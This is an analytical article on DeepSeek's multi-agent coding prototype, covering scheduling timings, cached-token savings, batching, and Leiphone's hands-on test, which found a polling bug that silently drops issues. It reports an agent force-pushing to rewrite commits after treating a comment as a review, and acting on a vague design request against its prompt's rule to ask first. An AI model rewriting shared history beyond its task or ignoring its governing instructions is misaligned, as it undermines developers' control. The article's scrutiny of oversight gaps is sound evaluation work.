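How much faster parallel work is depends mostly on how quickly the requests arrive. Suppose there are 20 requests, each needs ten minutes of work, and they arrive at regular intervals. With enough Workers, each one takes about ten minutes from request to result, however close together they come. With a single session that finishes one task before starting the next, the times would be:

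| Interval between requests | Median | 95th percentile (the 19th of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 10 min | 10 min |
| 9 minutes | 19.5 min | 28 min |
| 5 minutes | 57.5 min | 100 min |

If requests arrive every 15 minutes, the session is always free for the next one, and extra Workers don't help. If they arrive every nine minutes, each request waits one minute longer than the one before it, and the delay is considerable by the end of the run. DeepSeek chose the stream, so it also chose how much parallel work could help. None of the press accounts of the experiment gives the length of a run or the time between requests. A team that sends its agent three requests a day should expect little or no speedup.

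The prompt matters too. 钱 and colleagues write that the 29.5 minutes came from a "neutral" prompt, presumably one that neither encouraged nor discouraged using subagents. The word suggests that DeepSeek also tried other prompts, but 钱 and colleagues give results only for this one.

A prompt could instead tell the session to start a subagent for every request and remain available for new messages. If the subagents could run in the background, much of the gap might disappear. But the team already counts a session with such a prompt as a two-layer architecture, so the experiment would then compare two versions of that architecture.

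The result with the neutral prompt suggests that developers can't just add a subagent tool and expect the model to work in parallel. They have to tell it to do so, or build the division of work into the system as DeepSeek did. But five runs can't establish that the model never delegates, because a model that used the tool in 45% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of five. Another model, or a later version of the same one, might also behave differently.

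### What subscriptions save

DeepSeek also ran the Super-agent without subscriptions, so later messages about a task went through the Router instead of straight to the Worker. The Router then made about 30% more decisions, and the system read 31.77 million cached tokens, about 37% more than the 23.23 million it read with subscriptions.

A cached token is a piece of text that the model has already processed. The model has to calculate internal values for every token in its input before it can answer. Each call repeats the session so far, so the server can keep the values for the old part and calculate only those for the new part.

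This works only if the beginning of the input is exactly the same as before. If the harness changes a word near the start of the session, the server has to recalculate everything after it, so harnesses usually add new messages at the end.

Agents depend heavily on this kind of reuse. The vLLM project develops software for running language models on servers, and its *vLLM x AgentX* (2026) lists long contexts and extensive reuse of earlier input among the typical features of agent workloads.

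Many providers charge less for cached tokens because loading stored values takes much less computation than calculating them. For example, at $1 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones, the additional 8.54 million tokens in DeepSeek's experiment would cost about $0.85 instead of $8.54.

The additional tokens also take little computing time on a well-tuned server. The vLLM project reports speeds of up to 130,000 tokens per second per graphics processor with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on a public agent benchmark. At that speed, one processor would process them in 66 seconds. An ordinary server would be slower, but the increase looks much smaller in money and time than in tokens.

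Cached reads rose somewhat more than decisions did, which makes sense if most of those reads came from the Router. Without subscriptions, the Router makes more calls, and each call also includes the extra messages that earlier calls left in its session. If the number of calls also rose by 30%, the average call read about 5% more from the cache.

The higher figures come from a version of the Super-agent without subscriptions, and they show that subscriptions save about 27% of the cached tokens. 李 correctly describes subscriptions as reducing overhead, while 钱 and colleagues wrongly present the increase as a tradeoff for the Super-agent's speed.

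Subscriptions saved fewer decisions than one might expect from the design. If removing them adds 30%, only about 23% of the decisions made without them were about messages that a Worker could have received directly. The stream probably contained few follow-up messages, since most of it was noise. Subscriptions should save more on a real project, where one pull request can attract 40 comments.

Press reports on the experiment don't include completion times for the version without subscriptions, so they show that subscriptions save tokens but not that they make tasks finish sooner.

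### Batching and the size of the batches

When the Router handled several waiting messages in one call, its inference time per decision fell from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds, according to 李. Inference time is the time the model takes to process its input and write its output. At the faster rate, 300 decisions would take eight minutes instead of 32.

李 doesn't give the batch size, but we can work out a minimum. If a call with one message takes 6.4 seconds, and a call with several messages takes at least as long, a batch must contain at least four messages to bring the time per decision down to 1.6 seconds.

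The real number was probably higher, because each message adds some time to the call. Using the approximation from earlier, in which a call takes a fixed time a plus an additional time b for every message, the batch sizes would be:

| Additional time per message (b) | Messages per call needed for 1.6 s each | Time for the whole call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 4 | 6.4 s |
| 0.4 s | 5 | 8 s |
| 1 s | 9 | 14.4 s |
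| 1.3 s | 17 | 27.2 s |

All of these are plausible for a busy chat. With five messages in a call, people wait a couple of seconds longer and the model has few messages to keep apart. With 17, however, they wait almost half a minute and the model has to make 17 correct decisions at once. It's also unclear whether 1.6 seconds was the average during the experiment or the best result.

Batching alone can't explain much of the difference in completion times, because it saves 4.8 seconds per decision and a typical task took more than 12 minutes. It matters more only when a burst of messages would otherwise leave a long queue at the Router.

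The figures also measure only speed, and a Router could be fast by ignoring messages. To judge whether batching is safe, we would need the share of correct decisions at each batch size, which the press accounts don't include.

### Total token use

李 concludes that the Super-agent uses more tokens to finish sooner and more reliably. 字母榜 also mentions the extra token use, but neither source gives token totals for the two arrangements, so a team can't calculate the extra cost.

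Some extra use is likely because each Worker starts with its own instructions and may have to read files that another Worker has already read. Each Worker also writes reports, which the Router then has to process.

But a single session isn't necessarily cheaper, because it rereads its entire history on every call. Suppose each of 20 tasks takes 20 calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the session. Twenty separate Workers would read about 4 million tokens in total. One session that did all the tasks in a row would read about 80 million, because every call in the last task would include the history of the other 19. Most of these would be cheap cached tokens, and a harness can shorten the session by summarising old parts of it.

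The Super-agent used more tokens anyway, possibly because the simulated tasks were short. A short task adds little to a single session's history, while the Router and the separate Workers use nearly as many tokens as they would for a long one. If so, the difference could shrink or even reverse on real code.

### Scheduling and hard tasks

钱 and colleagues report that the team acknowledges it didn't assess the quality of real code. 李 adds that the load was synthetic and the environment simplified, and treats the results as a preliminary reference rather than a conclusion about a finished product.

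These are serious limits. The experiment measures scheduling, meaning how soon each arrangement starts a task and how long the task waits for others. It doesn't test whether an agent can find a difficult bug. Judged by completion time alone, a Worker that rounds the order total just before printing it, which might take five minutes, would beat one that spends an hour changing every price to whole cents.

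The architecture is meant to improve scheduling. A Router doesn't make a Worker's model any better at programming, so it's reasonable for DeepSeek to test the scheduling without also testing the quality of the code.

The two are harder to separate in a real project. When parallel Workers make conflicting changes, as with the whole-cent prices and the receipts, somebody has to fix the combined result, and the completion times of the individual tasks don't include that work. A single session is less prone to such conflicts, so a simplified environment where they are rare or absent would favour the Super-agent.

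Missed requests could also distort the times, because a request that the agent overlooks never gets a completion time. If DeepSeek calculated its percentiles only from finished tasks, an arrangement that missed the two hardest requests in every run would look faster as a result. Neither 钱 and colleagues nor 李 reports how many of the 20 requests each arrangement found, or how often it started work on a message that wasn't a request.

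If the runs were consistent, their small number may matter less than the choice of what to measure. If all five Super-agent runs were faster than all five single-session runs, the probability of that by chance would be only 1 in 252. But repeating one stream five times mainly shows how much the model varies on that stream. To find out whether the result holds for busier or quieter teams, DeepSeek would have to vary the stream.

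The biggest gap in the experiment is that the reported results don't measure demands on human attention, the limit that the article starts with. For example, they don't include how many questions the agents asked or how long people spent checking their work. The single session is also a weak stand-in for what developers do now. A developer with four sessions open already gets four tasks done in parallel, but has to switch between them. A comparison with that developer would test the team's argument much more directly if it measured both the time until the fixes were ready and the minutes of human work.

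Faster completion may not help such a developer. If 20 pull requests each take 15 minutes to review, one person needs five hours to review them all, whether they are ready after 16 minutes or 30.

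## An outside test by the Chinese technology site Leiphone

DeepSeek's timings may not apply to the public code, but anyone can install and try that code. Leiphone tried it on a small restaurant ordering program named kitchen-order. The tester, who signs as Rhea, first checked whether the prototype can work on several tasks at once, then took up two of the four open questions in DeepSeek's article: how people can step in when they have no session to open, and how to keep the system secure and private.

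The program has six modules, 12 automated tests and no outside dependencies. The reporters planted their bugs in it and put it in a private GitHub repository. They gave the agent its own GitHub account and a dedicated system account on their computer. The Workers ran on DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the Router on the lighter V4.1-Flash.

The reporters kept the acceptance tests, used to judge whether a fix is correct, outside the repository. This prevented the Workers from tailoring their code to the tests or editing the tests. A superficial fix might still pass.

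### Five requests that disappeared

Rhea opened five issues within six seconds. Each mentioned the agent's account and asked it to fix one bug in one file:

- Order totals have small decimal errors.
- The stock of an ingredient can fall below zero.
- Dishes come out in reverse order.
- Times on receipts lack their leading zeros, so five past nine might appear as 9:5.
- A search for a dish fails if the capital letters don't match.

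Three minutes later, the agent hadn't acknowledged any of the issues, the web panel showed no Workers, and there was no error message. But GitHub had produced all five notifications, and the prototype's database showed that it had read the issues.

Leiphone found the cause in the source code. The prototype polls GitHub, checking for new notifications every 60 seconds. It accepts only issues created after the previous poll began, presumably so that it doesn't start on old ones. But GitHub's notification of a mention appears about 20 seconds after the issue (22 seconds in this test). If a poll begins during that delay, it finds no notification. The next poll finds one, but the prototype rejects the issue because it was created before the previous poll began.

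Here is what happens to two issues that somebody opens 20 seconds apart, if the prototype polls at the start of every minute:

| | First issue | Second issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of the issue | 10:00:30 | 10:00:50 |
| Notification appears | 10:00:50 | 10:01:10 |
| First poll that finds it | 10:01:00 | 10:02:00 |
| Cutoff (start of the previous poll) | 10:00:00 | 10:01:00 |
| Result | Newer than the cutoff, so the prototype accepts it | Older than the cutoff, so the prototype skips it |

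Waiting longer doesn't help the second issue, because the cutoff moves forward by a minute with every poll. Rhea points out that, contrary to the documentation, a new issue doesn't always arrive at the next poll.

### How often the prototype loses an issue

The prototype skips issues opened in the last 20 seconds before a poll. An issue opened at a random moment therefore has a 20/60, or one in three, chance of being skipped, which is also Leiphone's rough estimate. With the measured delay of 22 seconds, the chance is 37%.

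We can take the calculation further. If L is the delay of the notification and P is the time between polls, the prototype loses a share L/P of all new issues, as long as L is smaller than P. A developer who thinks the agent is slow to notice issues might make it poll more often, but this makes the fault worse:

| Time between polls | Share of issues lost with a 20-second delay |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 7% |
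| 60 seconds | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 67% |
| 20 seconds or less | Practically all |

The prototype had about a 23% chance of losing all five issues. Rhea posted them within six seconds, so if the first fell into the 20-second gap, the others probably did too. To lose all five, the first had to arrive in the first 14 seconds of the gap, which opens once a minute, so the probability is 14/60. If each issue had an independent one-in-three chance of getting lost, the probability would be only (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%.

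| What happens to the five issues | All within six seconds | At unrelated times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prototype loses all of them | 23% | 0.4% |
| It loses some of them | 20% | 86% |
| It loses none of them | 57% | 13% |

Both columns average 1.7 lost issues out of five. Issues sent in a quick burst mostly all get through or all disappear, so a burst is a poor way to test the prototype. More than half of the teams that tried it this way would see nothing wrong, and about a quarter would probably think they had installed it incorrectly.

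Leiphone advises users not to post too many issues at once, to check after a minute whether the agent has acknowledged each one, and to add a comment if it hasn't. The check is the useful part of this advice, because spreading the issues out doesn't reduce the average number lost. Waiting two minutes would be safer than one, since the agent took about 83 seconds to acknowledge its tasks when everything worked.

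### Two bug reports and a patch

Other users had already run into the fault. Leiphone found a bug report from 31 October, the day of the release, that describes two defects. One of them causes messages to be lost when a notification comes late. The person who filed the report fixed the code in a fork, a separate copy of the project. Another user independently reproduced the fault on 2 November.

A second report, from 3 November, identifies the same comparison of times that Rhea found and includes a patch that moves the cutoff back by five minutes. In the example above, the 10:02:00 poll would then accept anything created after 9:56:00, including the issue from 10:00:50. Successive polls would also find the same issue several times, so the patch uses each Trigger's identifier to drop the repeats. It also adds a regression test that fails if the fault returns. Someone reproduced this fault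 too, on 5 November.

The patch covers notifications that arrive up to five minutes late, 15 times the usual delay. It could still miss issues if GitHub's notifications were delayed longer. A program that recorded which issues it had handled, and processed every other issue that mentioned it, wouldn't need a limit on how late a notification can be. It would need another way to skip issues from before its installation.

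At the time of the test, only community users had replied to the two reports. That observation probably dates from 11 November or earlier, since the copy on NetEase carries that date, but no later reply from DeepSeek has turned up. DeepSeek warned that the software isn't ready for production, and one wrong comparison is not unusual in a research prototype. But a team that installs the original code has to find and apply the patch, or check every issue by hand.

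### The second attempt

Rhea commented on each of the five issues and mentioned the agent again. This time Rhea posted right after a poll finished, which gave GitHub most of a minute to produce the notifications before the next poll.

The acknowledgements began to appear about 83 seconds later, and the panel showed five Workers running at once. The last Worker's fix was ready to merge 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment. All five pull requests passed the hidden tests and broke none of the existing ones. Each changed only the file with the bug and its tests. The agent replied once in each issue and didn't mix them up.

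This is a good result because it shows that people outside DeepSeek can use the public code to turn several issues at a time into correct pull requests. The small size of the changes also matters, because reviewing a Worker's unrelated "improvements" can take more time than the bug was worth.

More than a third of the 3 minutes and 38 seconds passed before the first acknowledgement, probably largely because the agent was waiting for the next poll. The remaining work took about two and a quarter minutes. If every Worker needed all of that time, five tasks in a row would have taken 11 minutes. But a single session would have needed to read the small program only once, so it might have been much quicker. The trial had no single session for comparison, so it confirms that the Workers run in parallel but doesn't measure how much time this saves. We also can't compare the result with the median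 of 12.4 minutes that 钱 and colleagues report from DeepSeek's experiment, because the tasks were different.

The time also starts with the last comment, so it leaves out the three minutes that Rhea waited in vain, the search through the source code and the five extra comments. The prototype is supposed to save human attention, but this trial required quite a lot of it. A team that has applied the patch would avoid the wait and the extra work, but would still have five pull requests to review.

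The tasks were easy in several respects. A model can probably read all six modules of kitchen-order at once, whereas in a large project finding the right file is often most of the work. Each issue was a request for one specific fix, and each bug was in a separate file, so the Workers couldn't interfere with each other's changes. DeepSeek's team says that separate sessions are enough for unrelated tasks, so the trial didn't need the Router's overview of the work, which is the main reason for having a Router. A harder test could have one Worker switch to whole-cent prices while another changes how the receipts print them.

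Five successes are also consistent with a wide range of success rates. An agent that solves 55% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving five in a row.

The finding about the polling fault probably applies to other projects better than the five fixes do. The fault depends on the clock and on GitHub's delay, so a company with 10,000 files would lose the same third of its new issues. But its bugs would be much harder to fix than a missing zero.

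### Changing or stopping a task halfway

In the next trial, Rhea changed a request while a Worker was handling it, added code to the Worker's branch, told the agent to stop and made a vague request.

The agent handled the first two. It acted on the changed request and left Rhea's commit, a saved set of changes, intact on the branch. But at one point it did a force push, which replaces the history of a branch on GitHub with a different version. This can delete commits that a colleague has added in the meantime.

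The reason was a rule in the prototype that tells the agent to name reviewers as co-authors of each commit. Rhea had announced the change of mind in a comment on the pull request, and the agent treated the comment as a code review. Adding a name to an existing commit means rewriting it. This did no harm, because only the agent's own commits were on the branch at that moment, and it used a protected kind of force push, which normally refuses to overwrite changes that the sender hasn't seen yet. A team might still prefer the agent to leave finished commits alone and credit the reviewer in the next one. The rule also makes someone a co-author for changing their mind, which could confuse a colleague who later looks for the person who knows that code.

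When Rhea told the agent to stop during a task, it stopped within 35 seconds. That is fast enough for most purposes, but Rhea tried this only once. If the instruction reached the agent through the same polling as a new issue, the delay depended partly on chance, and another attempt could take more than a minute. The kitchen-order tests are also probably short, and with Harness's default settings a long test run would have delayed the stop.

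In another attempt, the instruction came too late because the Worker had already delivered its fix. The agent closed the task but left the pull request open, and it didn't reply that it had stopped. This will happen often with small bugs. If a fix takes two minutes and a message can take one minute to arrive, a developer has very little time to change their mind.

It isn't obvious whether the agent should close the pull request, because the developer may want to discard the change or may just want no further work on it. In the second case, closing it would be annoying. The agent could settle this with a short question, such as "The fix was already finished. Should I close the pull request?" If it doesn't ask and leaves the pull request open, a colleague who hasn't followed the discussion may see that it passes all its tests and merge it.

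Rhea concedes that the documentation doesn't promise a reply to "stop". The silence also fits DeepSeek's rule against unnecessary messages. But someone who tries to stop a program usually wants to know whether it worked. The prototype acknowledges new tasks, so it could acknowledge a stop too, and a thumbs-up on the developer's comment would be enough.

Leiphone reports that the agent didn't ask a question about the vague request, which surprised Rhea more than any other result. Rhea expected a question because of DeepSeek's instructions for the agent. According to the documentation, it should ask one specific question at a time. Under the prompt, it may not choose a visual format based only on a subjective remark about appearance, and it should stop if the direction isn't settled. If a colleague wrote that the receipts look ugly, for example, the agent would have to find out what the colleague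 had in mind before redesigning them.

The agent just tried something, which DeepSeek's instructions rule out for questions of taste. One could defend this, because an attempt takes very little work in a program this small, and many people find it easier to criticise a finished design than to describe the one they want. Ignoring the prompt that governs merging in the same way would do more harm.

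### The cost and the security verdict

Leiphone says its model calls cost 3.99 yuan, a little over half a US dollar. Even if all of that went on the five fixes, each cost about 0.80 yuan, or 11 cents, on average. The total doesn't include the computer that ran the agent or the reporters' time, which would have cost far more.

Such a low price would make unrequested fixes much easier to justify. In the earlier break-even example, an attempt cost $2, and if only one attempt in 20 led to a pull request, the team had to accept 92% of the fixes. At 11 cents an attempt, it would need to accept only 29%, and nearly all of the remaining cost would be the developer's review time. But fixing a bug in a large program will take many more tokens than fixing one in kitchen-order, particularly if the Worker first has to figure out how to reproduce it.

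Leiphone is less favourable about security, concluding that permission control and human intervention still have clear gaps. A team can't tell from this general verdict which settings are safe, but it does mean that DeepSeek's documented checks on who may start work aren't enough by themselves.

The reporters also limited the risk by giving the agent its own accounts and a private repository, so their trial can't show how the agent would hold up on a public project.

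### Depending on the Router to learn what it missed

With the Super-agent, people no longer have to watch every agent, but they depend on the Router to report what the others are doing. This dependence is Rhea's main worry, because if the Router misses a message, people may have no way to find out. Rhea considers a lost request worse than a slow one because people can see when an agent is slow.

A developer who manages several sessions by hand can also forget an issue, and probably does so fairly often with six windows open. But that developer starts each session themselves, and so knows which tasks have begun. With a Super-agent, someone can hand over a task and move on, believing it is being handled, when no agent is working on it.

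The five lost issues are a good example, although ordinary code discarded them before the Router's model could judge them. A stronger model would have made no difference, and the Router couldn't have warned anyone about requests it never received. Even the Watchdog described in DeepSeek's article might not have helped, because it checks whether agents are making progress, and there was no Worker to check.

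Rhea noticed the loss only because they had just posted the issues and were waiting for an answer. In auto mode, nobody may be waiting, so a fault like this could go unnoticed for weeks.

Leiphone's story of the badly informed emperor warns against relying on only one source. Software teams already have some sources besides the Router, since they can see pull requests and the issues that led to them on GitHub, regardless of what the Router reports. These records help most with work that a Worker has finished, because a request that never became a task leaves only an unanswered issue among many others.

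A small program could find many of those. Every few minutes, it would compare GitHub's list of mentions with the prototype's Tickets and alert a developer to any mention that still had no Ticket. In Rhea's test, it would have found five mentions and no Tickets. It wouldn't need a language model, and it should run independently of the prototype so that the same fault can't disable both.

This only works for explicit requests, because a program can't tell which chat messages should have become tasks. For implicit requests, somebody would have to keep reading a sample of the chat after the switch to auto. Otherwise the team's only evidence of how well the Router is doing would come from the Router itself.
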